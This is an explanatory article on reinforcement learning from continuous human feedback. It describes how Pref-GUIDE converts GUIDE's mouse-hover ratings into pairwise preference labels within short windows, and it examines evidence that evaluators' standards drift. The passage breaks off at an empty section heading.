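# Turning continuous human reward signals into pairwise preference labels

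## What is a continuous human reward signal, and how does an agent learn from it?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Sometimes a person supplies part of the reward by watching the system act and rating it from moment to moment, for instance by moving a mouse along a scale from bad to good. These ratings form a continuous human reward signal. Nobody can keep rating for long, so researchers train a neural network on the recorded ratings and then use its output in place of the person's. They can fit the network directly to the numbers, or they can compare moments close together in time and fit it to labels of the form "this was better than that". *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses comparisons, which it derives from human ratings that Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) collected for an earlier system, *GUIDE*. It does so mainly because a person's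 idea of good behaviour can shift during a session, so a rating of +0.5 in the second minute may not mean the same thing as +0.5 in the ninth.

### Agents, policies and sparse rewards

The agent is the system that learns, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. GUIDE multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward of 10 that arrives twenty steps from now counts as about 8.2.

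Reward functions are often hard to write. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that success is difficult to define formally in many applications, and that a sparse reward, which carries little information until the agent succeeds, may be a poor signal to learn from. In one of the GUIDE tasks, for example, an agent searches a maze for a treasure, losing 1 point per step and gaining 10 when it finds the treasure. Until it first succeeds, every step receives the same penalty, whether it opens up a new part of the maze or leads back into a corner already searched. Designers can add intermediate rewards by hand, a practice known as reward shaping, but agents sometimes collect these rewards and never reach the goal. A person watching can usually tell a sensible search from aimless wandering without a formula.

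### From button presses to a hovering mouse

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) was an influential early system of this kind. Knox and Stone (2008) reported in *TAMER* that a Tetris agent under human guidance cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game. They said it learned an order of magnitude faster than the best agents that learned alone.

Knox and Stone (2009) set out the full procedure, a short loop, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A trainer watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals, by pressing buttons or by any other means that yields a number. At each time step, the program reads the feedback received since the last step. If the feedback is not zero, the program compares it with the value its model predicted for the last action and corrects the model by a fraction of the error. The agent then takes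 the action with the highest predicted feedback. The program does not update the model when the trainer is silent, since the trainer may have looked away or stopped because the policy is already good enough. In their instructions to Tetris trainers, Knox and Stone planned for about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes of real training.

TAMER treats the trainer's feedback as a direct label on recent behaviour and learns to predict it by ordinary supervised learning. It uses no environment reward, and it does not add up future feedback, on the assumption that an attentive trainer has already weighed an action's long-term effects when rating it. Knox and Stone observe that if the model ranks the actions in every state in the same order as the trainer's own ratings would, the agent acts just as it would with perfect knowledge of those ratings. The exact numbers therefore hardly matter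 for such an agent, which is an early hint that comparisons might serve as well as scores.

The first TAMER agents handled only simple descriptions of the state. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's model with a deep neural network that takes screen images as input. The new agent was tested on the Atari game Bowling, and after 15 minutes of feedback it often scored higher than its trainer. Several deep reinforcement learning methods without a trainer had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

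People need time to see and react, so their feedback always refers to something that has already happened. Warnell and colleagues dealt with this through a weight in the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For one state s, one action a and one feedback value h, the loss is

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where Ĥ(s, a) is the network's prediction and w is the probability that the trainer meant h for that state and action. They assumed that the delay is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 4 seconds. A button press at second 10 therefore counts towards everything the agent did between second 6 and second 9.8, good moves and bad ones alike.

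Buttons remained the usual way to give feedback for years, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021). In the GUIDE paper, Zhang and colleagues object that choosing and clicking the right button distracts the trainer, that a choice between good, neutral and bad loses all the ratings in between, and that the time window needs tuning for each study. In GUIDE, the person instead hovers the mouse over a rating window, and the cursor's position gives a value at every decision step. Ji and Chen give the range as −1 to 1, compared with the three values −1, 0 and 1 in TAMER.

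Each such number is called scalar feedback, and the person who gives it is the evaluator. The feedback stream is the sequence of these values over a session, each paired with the behaviour it rates. In Pref-GUIDE, the rated behaviour is a clip of three consecutive images together with the agent's actions. Ten consecutive values cover five seconds, so ten minutes of feedback contains about 1,200 values.

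Because they had ratings at every step, Zhang and colleagues could also drop the time window and shift the whole stream back by a fixed amount, 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the two maze tasks. They chose these values in preliminary experiments on themselves and used them for every evaluator, although they acknowledge that the delay varies between individuals and environments. Even a half-second error matters at two ratings per second. If an evaluator takes 1.5 seconds to respond in a maze task, each rating is attached to the decision after the one they meant to rate.

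### GUIDE's two phases

While the evaluator is present, GUIDE adds the feedback to the environment reward:

reward = feedback + environment reward

In the treasure maze, a step that the evaluator rates +0.6 yields a total reward of −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and a step rated −0.8 yields −1.8. The two steps have the same environment reward but different totals, so the agent can learn from the difference long before it first finds the treasure. Zhang and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate the future reward from those actions.

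Adding human feedback to environment reward is convenient, but once feedback enters a sum over many steps, the size of the ratings matters as well as how they rank. An evaluator who rates every step in the maze at +0.9 cancels most of the time penalty, so the agent loses only 0.1 per step for taking longer. In 2009, Knox and Stone had kept the two signals apart, arguing that they contain different information and deserve different treatment. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) then examined how to use both.

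The evaluator leaves after ten minutes. By then, GUIDE has trained an additional network on the feedback stream, a reward model that takes a state and an action as input and predicts the feedback. The network is trained by regression, minimising the distance between the feedback f and the prediction f̂. Over a whole set of ratings, this is equivalent to minimising the sum of squared errors, (f − f̂)². The GUIDE team held out one trajectory in five and used the prediction error on those trajectories to decide when to stop training, so that the network would not merely memorise the ratings. After the evaluator leaves, the agent continues training with the predictions in place of human feedback.

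Behind the reward model stands an assumption that Zhang and colleagues state openly: human feedback implicitly follows a mapping

H(s, a) = f

from the state and the action to the rating. Time does not appear in the formula, and neither does the agent's earlier behaviour or the evaluator's patience. If an evaluator gives the same clip +0.6 in the second minute and −0.2 in the ninth, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, +0.2, which matches the evaluator's opinion at neither moment. A larger network would not help, because the two ratings have identical inputs.

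The assumption was doubtful from the beginning. Knox and Stone conjectured in 2009 that trainers expect more as the agent improves, and the GUIDE paper itself says that evaluation criteria often change during training. TAMER could partly adapt to such changes because the trainer stayed and each new signal corrected the model. GUIDE's model can't be corrected this way in its second phase, because no trainer is present.

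### The tasks, the evaluators and the results

The experiments ran on a platform that Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) describe in *CREW*. The platform connects people and learning agents in real time, and the team used it to run 50 human sessions within a week. The agents learned from images in three tasks.

| Task | What the agent chooses | Environment reward | Shift of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
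| Bowling | Start position of the ball, distance before it steers, direction of steering | Number of pins hit, after each of 10 rolls | 2 seconds |
| Find Treasure | Next destination in a maze | −1 per step, +10 for the treasure | 1 second |
| Hide and Seek 1v1 | Next destination while it chases a moving hider | −1 per step, +10 for catching the hider | 1 second |

In both maze tasks, the agent has a top-down view of the area it has explored so far, and a planning routine steers it to the destination it picks. An attempt at Find Treasure lasts at most 15 seconds. The hider in Hide and Seek follows fixed rules and does not learn. It avoids obstacles and moves away when the seeker comes near.

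The 50 evaluators were adults who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithms and were told only to assess the agent's performance. Most earlier studies in the field had used fewer than ten people, often the designers themselves. Each evaluator also took six short cognitive tests, including tests of reaction time and mental rotation. Zhang and colleagues report ten minutes of feedback followed by ten minutes of training without the evaluator. However, Ji and Chen, describing the same data, report five minutes of feedback per person for Bowling, so the amount of Bowling data is uncertain.

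In Bowling, all methods performed about equally, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG alone. In the maze tasks, GUIDE reached a success rate up to 30 percent higher than DDPG without human feedback, and it matched the agents without feedback in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 evaluators, GUIDE also beat the GUIDE team's own version of Deep TAMER, rebuilt for continuous actions, by up to 40 points in success rate. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents were uncovering the treasure maze faster than DDPG agents, although this comparison used only the 15 evaluators with the best test scores.

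Those 15 evaluators also trained better agents, with results closer to those of an agent trained on a dense reward that experts wrote by hand. That reward favored exploring while the target was out of sight and being close to it once it was visible. Across the whole group, evaluators with higher test scores tended to train better agents, and mental rotation and mental fitting were the best predictors of success. The strength of the relation is unclear because the correlation coefficient given in the paper is not between −1 and 1, as it must be.

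These results are good evidence that live human ratings help an agent in a maze, but weaker evidence that the regression model works. The success rates after twenty minutes combine the effects of ten minutes of training with a person and ten with the model. An agent can benefit a good deal from the first phase even if the model is a poor substitute for the person in the second. The team checked the model directly only by plotting its predictions on a few new trajectories and judging them sensible. Ji and Chen set out to improve the second phase and kept GUIDE's first phase unchanged.

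### Learning from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning, an older method, avoids the scale altogether by having a person compare two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe a well-known 2017 version by Paul Christiano and co-workers, in which the person sees two clips of one to two seconds side by side. The person's answer becomes a preference label y. In Ji and Chen's notation, y is 1 if the person preferred clip A, 0 if they preferred clip B, and 0.5 if they had no preference.

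The reward model still has to produce a score for each clip, because the agent needs a number to learn from. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores with choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two clips, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose the network scores clip A at 1.0 and clip B at 0.2. Since exp(1.0) is about 2.72 and exp(0.2) is about 1.22, the probability that a person prefers A is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.22), or about 0.69. With equal scores it would be 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 6.0 and 5.2 would also give 0.69. This means the zero point of the scale can't be determined from the labels.

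Training compares these probabilities with the labels. For one pair, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −( y × log P(A over B) + (1 − y) × log P(B over A) )

and the total loss is the sum over all pairs. In the example, with natural logarithms, a person who preferred A (y = 1) produces a loss of −log 0.69, about 0.37. A person who preferred B (y = 0) produces −log 0.31, about 1.17, and training then pushes the score of A down and the score of B up. With no preference (y = 0.5) the loss is the average of the two, 0.77. It falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal, so a label of 0.5 pulls two scores together. (That this minimum looks like the probability above is a coincidence: it is the natural logarithm of 2.)

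A person comparing two clips doesn't have to decide whether one deserves +0.4 or +0.6, and can leave most of the agent's behaviour unlabelled. According to Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, the 2017 method needed feedback on as little as 1 percent of the agent's actions. They also note that comparing two clips may take more time and thought than giving a single rating.

That effort is especially inconvenient while an agent runs live. The evaluator would have to look away from the current game to study two clips, while the agent either waited or continued without guidance. Someone who needed five seconds per comparison would finish 120 in ten minutes, whereas hovering the mouse would produce about 1,200 ratings in the same time. The answers would also come too late to serve as rewards for what the agent is doing now. The kind of platform that Zhang, Ji and Chen contrast with CREW has this limitation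 because it shows people stored behaviour rather than the agent's current experience.

Comparison methods also need a source of clips, usually recorded behaviour or several copies of the agent running in parallel. Warnell and colleagues noted that the 2017 method needs a simulator in the background and on the order of 10 million time steps during the interaction, whereas Deep TAMER needed a few thousand. A robot in a real room has no such supply of behaviour to draw on. Ji and Chen add that training can become unstable when the policy and the reward model keep changing each other in alternating rounds.

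Ji and Chen therefore did not change the evaluator's task. In their experiments, people still hover a mouse over a scale and never see two clips side by side. A program later derives the comparisons from the recorded feedback.

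## Do people change their standards while an agent learns?

Pref-GUIDE compares only ratings from the same few seconds, which makes sense if an evaluator's standard changes over longer periods. The clearest evidence that it can change comes from a small experiment with a virtual dog. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to rate the same step after watching the dog behave badly, tolerably or well.

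### The virtual dog

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They had to train the dog to walk to a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. After every step they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through doing nothing, to praise and treats. The researchers coded its position as a number from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero. The slider started in the middle each time.

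Before training began, each person learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and saw examples of what that meant. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares. Alright dogs avoided them but made a detour, beginning with a step to the left. Good dogs took the shortest permitted route. Each dog then took three walks from the same starting square. On the first two it behaved as described, and on the third every dog made the detour, regardless of feedback. The first step of the third walk was therefore identical in all three groups, and people with a fixed standard should have given it the same ratings on average.

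| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean rating of the identical step | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero (Wilcoxon signed-rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

A Kruskal-Wallis test across all three groups was significant (p < 0.01). In pairwise tests, the "bad" group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons), while the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ reliably. The means of the "bad" and "alright" groups were 28 points apart, more than a quarter of the scale. On GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1, that would be a shift of about 0.56.

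The evidence is stronger for the difference between the groups than for the claim that people actively rewarded the detour after bad behaviour. That claim rests on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The mean in that group is also far below the median, so a minority must have punished the improved dog severely. MacGlashan and colleagues do not give the number of participants, but a rough estimate from the means, spreads and test statistics is about twenty people per group.

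Some of the spread is probably ordinary disagreement. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot during a card game and found that they gave different amounts of partial credit for the same failures. In an earlier dog-training study, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found that 17 of 39 people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, while another 17 tended to reward any step on the permitted path, even one leading away from the goal. Such differences make group means noisier, but they can't easily explain why only the "bad" group gave positive ratings on average.

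The experiment also allows a check that the paper does not include. People in the "alright" group saw the same first step three times, with no change in the dog's behaviour. Their ratings on the first two walks would show how much ratings vary, or fall, through repetition alone.

### Rating an action against the agent's habits

In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues call feedback policy-independent if it depends only on the quality of the action, and policy-dependent if it also depends on the agent's current policy. TAMER and GUIDE assume that feedback is policy-independent.

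MacGlashan and colleagues argue that policy-dependent feedback can be useful because it allows three teaching strategies that animal trainers use deliberately. In *diminishing returns*, the trainer praises a good action less and less as the agent adopts it, and so can withdraw gradually without a separate end to training. In *differential feedback*, the trainer praises large improvements more than small ones, which emphasises the behaviour that matters most. In *policy shaping*, the trainer rewards a mediocre action while it is still an improvement, then punishes it once the agent can do better.

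All of these patterns follow if feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect, with later rewards discounted, if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward, so it is the average of the Q values in that state, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the agent normally does.

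Suppose the dog chooses between three routes, and the green squares are worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. (These values are invented for illustration.) The advantages then depend on the dog's habits:

| What the dog usually does | V | Advantage of the green squares | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always crosses the green squares | 2 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
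| Crosses them half the time, otherwise makes the detour | 4 | −2 | +2 | +6 |
| Always makes the detour | 6 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Always takes the shortest route | 10 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

A trainer gives the detour +4 if the dog has been trampling the green squares, but −4 if the dog already knows the best route. The score for the shortest route falls from +8 to 0 as the dog adopts it. Within each row, however, the detour always scores 4 points more than the green squares, because a change in the dog's habit shifts every score by the same amount.

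A trainer can't look inside the agent, so feedback can follow the policy only if people can estimate the policy by watching. They seem to be good at this. In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight short "game days" and asked them after each day how capable it was. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.93 with the dog's true skill. Their judgements of how much it had improved since the previous day were nearly as accurate, with a correlation of 0.85.

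The advantage only partly fits the 2017 results. For a dog that always makes the detour, the detour has an advantage of zero, yet the "alright" group gave it −18.3. The formula also predicts the lowest mean for the "good" group, but that group's mean was higher, though not reliably, than the "alright" group's. People had been asking for the fastest route, so they may simply have penalized the detour. A mixture of a fixed standard and credit for improvement would describe the three means better than either alone. MacGlashan and colleagues still found the advantage a good enough model of feedback to base a learning algorithm, COACH, on it.

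It is uncertain how far any of this applies to GUIDE. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) write in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that feedback can vary with the task and the trainer, and that instructions can alter it. The dog trainers knew from the start how good their dog was supposed to be, which gave them a strong reason to judge it against its past. GUIDE's evaluators received no such description, but they watched a real learner for up to ten minutes, which leaves far more time for expectations to rise than three short walks do.

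### Relative judgement without a teaching strategy

The dog trainers may have changed their ratings without trying to teach. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge things against an *adaptation level*, a neutral point that depends on what they have recently experienced. A medium weight, for example, feels light after several heavy ones. In the same way, a detour would look good after two walks through the green squares and poor after two perfect walks.

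If people reward improvement, they judge a dog against its own past behaviour, whereas if they are adapting, they judge it against whatever dogs they have seen recently. An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by showing two walks by a bad dog, then describing a different dog's usual behaviour and showing that dog taking the detour. A higher rating for the new dog would point to adaptation, since it has not improved.

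Psychologists also study *sequential effects*, in which a judgement depends on the ones just before it. Ratings often lean towards the previous rating, which is called assimilation, and can at the same time shift away from earlier items, which is called contrast. A hovering mouse may strengthen assimilation simply because the cursor has to move from one rating to the next. The dog trainers' slider returned to the middle before each rating, whereas a GUIDE evaluator's cursor starts where the last judgement left it. Someone at +0.8 who sees a poor move has to cross most of the scale to reach −0.5 and may record several intermediate values on the way.

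### Tapering feedback and fatigue

Older studies had already found that trainers give less feedback as training continues. The largest record comes from Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. Cobot could suggest conversation topics, introduce users to one another and start word games, and any user could reward or punish it. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report five months of data from 2000, during which the agent took 63,123 of these actions. It received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions.

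Cobot's average reward fell over those months, even though the agent learned suitable behaviour for the users who expressed clear preferences. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was an inadequate measure of success in this setting. Users' preferences drifted as they got used to Cobot's behaviour or bored with it, and satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback. The falling average therefore reflected changes both in users' tastes and in who was still responding.

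Fatigue would also make feedback taper. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that it could explain the earlier findings, and they designed the dog experiment to avoid this problem. A tired trainer might press a button less often or leave a slider near the middle, but tiredness wouldn't explain why one group would reward a step that another group would punish. Three short walks are also unlikely to tire the trainers.

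The eight-day dog experiment falls between these cases. Everyone saw the same predetermined movements, so the dog's progress did not depend on their feedback. Its steps were random at first, then mostly correct, and perfect on days six and seven. Between the third day and the eighth, rewards for correct steps declined but remained positive. On the eighth day, the dog walked a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden it was supposed to avoid. People rated each step from −1 to 1 and gave this loop a total of +0.67. In the study's first experiment, a separate group had given the same six steps a total of +1.20 when rating isolated moves by 24 different dogs with no training history.

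Fatigue is a weak explanation here, because each person gave at most 48 ratings and their judgements of the dog's skill stayed accurate. Ho and colleagues suggest that some teachers were trying to wean the dog off rewards. This would have made sense because participants knew that the dog would have to perform alone at the end and that their bonus depended on the result. Weaning differs slightly from demanding more, because a teacher can think a step is just as good as before and still decide that the dog no longer needs a treat for it.

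Silence can also have several meanings. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, showed that trainers follow different strategies. Some do not respond to every action and may be more likely to reward a correct action explicitly than to punish a wrong one. Silence from such a trainer can be mild criticism, whereas silence from a satisfied Cobot user was closer to approval.

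GUIDE records ratings continuously from a hovering cursor, so its data has no such silences, but it can include ratings the evaluator didn't intend. If an evaluator's attention wanders while the cursor rests at +0.3, GUIDE keeps recording +0.3 for behaviour that nobody is judging. Falling or flattening feedback could reflect higher expectations, an evaluator weaning the agent off feedback, or fatigue.

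Researchers have sometimes allowed for changing standards in their models without measuring whether standards change. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) had an operator label actions in video games as good or bad, and they let the function behind those labels vary over time because the operator's expectations might change. Their training loss does not include time, though, so it treats opposite labels for the same action as conflicting even if the operator's expectations changed between them.

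### What the GUIDE recordings contain

Ji and Chen looked for changing standards in the feedback the GUIDE team had already collected. They hypothesised that evaluators first reward an agent for exploring or "trying" and later expect it to head for the goal. To test this, they ran the images in each clip through DINO, a pretrained network that converts an image into a long list of numbers, generally similar for similar images. They then used t-SNE to reduce these lists to two dimensions while keeping similar lists close together as far as possible. This produced a map for each evaluator and task, with one point per clip, coloured by the feedback the clip received.

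In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, the colours were mixed within neighbourhoods of the map, whereas each neighbourhood should have roughly one colour if similar behaviour always earned similar feedback. Ji and Chen saw no clear alignment between behaviour and feedback for most of the 50 evaluators. The colours were less obviously mixed in Bowling, which they attribute to its shorter horizon and rather static images. They judged this by eye and did not calculate how well a clip's position predicts its rating.

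A map of this kind can be misleading, so Ji and Chen also looked at individual clips. For one of the 50 evaluators, they selected eight evenly spread clips per task and paired each with its nearest neighbour on the map that was at least 100 time steps (about 50 seconds) away. They describe the paired clips as very similar or nearly identical, with very different ratings. These pairs are more concrete evidence than the map, but there are only 24 of them, all from one person.

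Together, the maps and the pairs are reasonable evidence of temporal inconsistency, meaning that similar behaviour receives different numbers at different times. This is already a problem for GUIDE's regression model. Ji and Chen also take the maps as support for their hypothesis that the evaluators' criteria shifted. The maps can't establish that, because their colours show the feedback but not when the evaluator gave it. If an evaluator's standard rose, similar behaviour would get higher ratings early and lower ones later, but random scatter would mix the colours just as well. Isbell and colleagues drew this distinction in their Cobot paper, noting that users may reward inconsistently even when their preferences are fixed.

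Noise is the simplest alternative explanation. People lose concentration, move the mouse too far or hesitate between two values. GUIDE also corrects for reaction time by a fixed amount, so it attaches an unusually slow judgement to the wrong clip. Two identical clips can then get opposite ratings because one rating was meant for another clip.

The clip may also leave out what the evaluator was reacting to, because it covers only about a second and a half of behaviour and the evaluator has watched everything before it. Suppose an agent in the treasure maze walks down a corridor for the first time, then walks down it again a few seconds later. If the two views look alike, the clips will be next to each other on the map of clips. An evaluator could still fairly rate the first +0.6 and the second −0.4 without changing standards. The agent's view includes a map of explored areas, which captures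 some of this history but doesn't show how often the agent has passed through the same place.

The analysis can make clips look more alike than they are. A general-purpose image encoder like DINO may barely register the few pixels that show where the agent is. t-SNE also distorts some distances to fit everything onto a flat map, so the nearest point on the map is not always the nearest in DINO's original output. Displaying the clips partly answers this objection for the 24 pairs. For the rest, searching for neighbours in the original output would have been a better check.

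The Bowling results are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Feedback is apparently more consistent in Bowling, perhaps because each roll is a short, fairly self-contained event, so a clip omits less of what the evaluator knows. But if Bowling evaluators gave feedback for only five minutes, as Ji and Chen report, their standards also had less time to change.

The other half of Pref-GUIDE's premise, that feedback is relatively consistent within short intervals, has even less direct support. Ji and Chen describe this as an observation, but their evidence concerns whole sessions and clips at least 100 steps apart. They would need to show that similar clips a few seconds apart receive closer ratings than similar clips a minute apart. Even that result would need careful interpretation, because a slow-moving cursor produces similar neighbouring values whether or not the evaluator's judgement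 is consistent.

### How to separate the causes

Replaying identical clips during a session would answer much of this question. An experimenter could record twenty short scenes beforehand, each with a few seconds of run-up so that the evaluator always has the same context. The program would insert them into the live display in the second, fifth and ninth minutes, repeat some after only a few seconds, and exclude the ratings of these clips from the agent's training. One group of evaluators would watch an agent that improves, and another would watch one whose skill stays the same.

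The possible causes would then leave different patterns:

| Cause | Repeats a few seconds apart | Repeats minutes apart, improving agent | Repeats minutes apart, unchanging agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Differ in both directions | Differ by about as much, with no trend | Differ by about as much, with no trend |
| Rising expectations | Mostly agree | Later ratings are lower | Little change |
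| Fatigue | Mostly agree | Ratings move towards a resting value or stop responding | The same as with an improving agent |
| Missing context in the clips | Mostly agree, since the run-up is the same | Mostly agree | Mostly agree |

Suppose ratings differ by about 0.2 in either direction when a scene is repeated immediately. Suppose also that the average rating of the twenty scenes falls from +0.5 in the second minute to −0.1 in the ninth, but only for people watching the improving agent. Noise could not produce a drop of 0.6 across twenty scenes, and fatigue should have affected both groups. Higher expectations would be the natural explanation, although adaptation to better behaviour would produce the same drop. Reaction time needs a separate check, such as inserting an obvious mistake and measuring how long people take to move the cursor.

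An easier first test could use the existing GUIDE recordings. It would count how often the later clip received the lower rating in pairs of similar-looking clips recorded far enough apart in time. That share should be close to one half if the rating differences are pure noise, and well above one half for most evaluators if their standards rise. Ji and Chen do not report this figure. It would show whether ratings move in a consistent direction, but not whether the cause is higher expectations, fatigue or the different situations that a better agent gets into.

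## How is the stream turned into preference pairs?

However much an evaluator's standard changes over ten minutes, Ji and Chen assume that it stays roughly constant for five seconds, and their program compares clips only within stretches of that length. They call the method Pref-GUIDE Individual because it uses one evaluator's feedback at a time. (An extension, Pref-GUIDE Voting, later combines the evaluators' reward models.)

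### The procedure

The program needs the feedback stream and two settings, the length of the moving window and the no-preference margin. Ji and Chen use windows of 10 clips, which span 5 seconds, and a margin of 5 percent of the feedback range. On a scale from −1 to 1, the margin is 0.1. Their Algorithm 1 then runs as follows:

1. Take the first 10 clips of the stream with their ratings.
2. Form every possible pair within this window. Ten clips give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
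3. Compare the two ratings in each pair. If they differ by less than the margin, record the label 0.5. Otherwise record 1 if the earlier clip has the higher rating, and 0 if the later clip does.
4. Move the window forward by one clip and repeat steps 2 and 3, until the window reaches the end of the stream.
5. Train a reward model on all the labels, using the Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss.

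For an earlier clip A and a later clip B, with ratings f(A) and f(B) and margin δ, the label y is

- 0.5 if |f(A) − f(B)| < δ
- 1 if f(A) − f(B) ≥ δ
- 0 if f(B) − f(A) ≥ δ

A difference of exactly 0.1 therefore counts as a preference. The program puts the earlier clip first only to avoid listing each pair twice. Swapping the clips and flipping the label would give the same loss.

### A window of four clips

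Suppose a shorter window contains four consecutive clips, A to D, which an evaluator rates 0.10, 0.16, 0.40 and −0.20, and the margin is 0.1. The table shows how all six pairs are labelled, and what happens if the evaluator is in a more generous mood and rates every clip 0.3 higher.

| Pair | Original ratings | Ratings with 0.3 added | Difference in both cases | Label in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
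| A and B | 0.10 and 0.16 | 0.40 and 0.46 | −0.06 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.70 | −0.30 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.10 and −0.20 | 0.40 and 0.10 | +0.30 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.16 and 0.40 | 0.46 and 0.70 | −0.24 | 0 |
| B and D | 0.16 and −0.20 | 0.46 and 0.10 | +0.36 | 1 |
| C and D | 0.40 and −0.20 | 0.70 and 0.10 | +0.60 | 1 |

The first pair, A and B, is a tie, and the other five are ordered. C is the best clip, D is the worst, and A and B are in between.

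Adding 0.3 to all four ratings leaves every label unchanged, because subtracting one rating from another cancels any shared offset. A regression model would have to fit four new targets. Its target for clip D would change from −0.20 (mild criticism) to +0.10 (mild praise), although the evaluator still considers D the worst of the four.

The labels also omit the size of the difference. C beats B by 0.24 and D by 0.60, but both enter the training data as preferences of equal strength.

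### The no-preference margin

An evaluator's hand does not stay perfectly still over the scale, so two clips they consider equally good will rarely receive identical numbers. Without a margin, the program would turn each accidental difference into a full preference.

How much the margin helps depends on how noisy the ratings are. Suppose each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ratings of two equally good clips would then differ by less than 0.1 about 84 percent of the time, and the program would correctly record a tie. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would record a tie only 52 percent of the time, and the remaining pairs would get a 0 or a 1 at random.

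A single margin suits some evaluators better than others. If someone keeps the cursor between 0 and 0.3 for the whole session, a margin of 0.1 is a third of the range they use, and many of their real preferences become ties. Ji and Chen used the same settings for everyone. They acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest that a warm-up phase could be used to set the margin and window length for each person.

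For the margin, they cite *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that replaces human teachers with programs that compare two clips by their true reward. The ideal teacher always picks the clip with more reward, however small the difference. One variant declares a tie when the difference is below a threshold, and another discards the pair when neither clip earns enough reward. On a hard task, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, agents did better with the teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs than with the ideal teacher. Agents often did poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers, for instance by flipping one preference in ten.

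These results support the decision not to force a choice between nearly equal clips. They are little help in deciding how wide the margin should be for human ratings, because Lee and colleagues applied their threshold to exact rewards, without the noise a human rater adds.

### Ties stay in the data

Ji and Chen keep close pairs and label them 0.5, according to both the method description and the printed algorithm in the Pref-GUIDE paper, although the abstract's phrase "filtering ambiguous feedback" suggests that these pairs are discarded. This matters because a tie pulls the two scores together, while a discarded pair would have no effect on the reward model.

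Ties can restore some of the information about the size of rating differences that the labels discard. For example, if three clips have ratings of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.22, the middle clip ties with each of the others, but the third beats the first because their ratings differ by 0.12. No set of scores can fit all three labels perfectly. If the labels count equally, the loss is lowest when each clip scores about 0.76 more than the one before it, which puts the middle clip halfway between the others, as in the original ratings. The model then gives the third clip a 68 percent chance of being preferred to the second and an 82 percent chance of being preferred to the first.

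If the program had filtered out the ties, only the label comparing the first and third clips would remain. No label would constrain the middle clip's score, and training would keep pushing the other two scores apart for as long as it ran.

Keeping ties is riskier when the evaluator hasn't made a judgement. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and co-workers let people call two clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers kept the equal pairs, splitting the label evenly between the clips, and left out the incomparable pairs.

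Pref-GUIDE cannot record that an evaluator was unable to compare two clips. If the cursor rests for thirty seconds while the evaluator looks away, the 51 windows in that period produce 2,295 ties about behaviour the evaluator did not watch. Discarding every window with a motionless cursor would remove these ties, but it would also remove periods when an attentive evaluator was steadily satisfied. Ji and Chen do not report what share of their labels are ties, so it is hard to know how much this matters in practice.

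### How many labels come out

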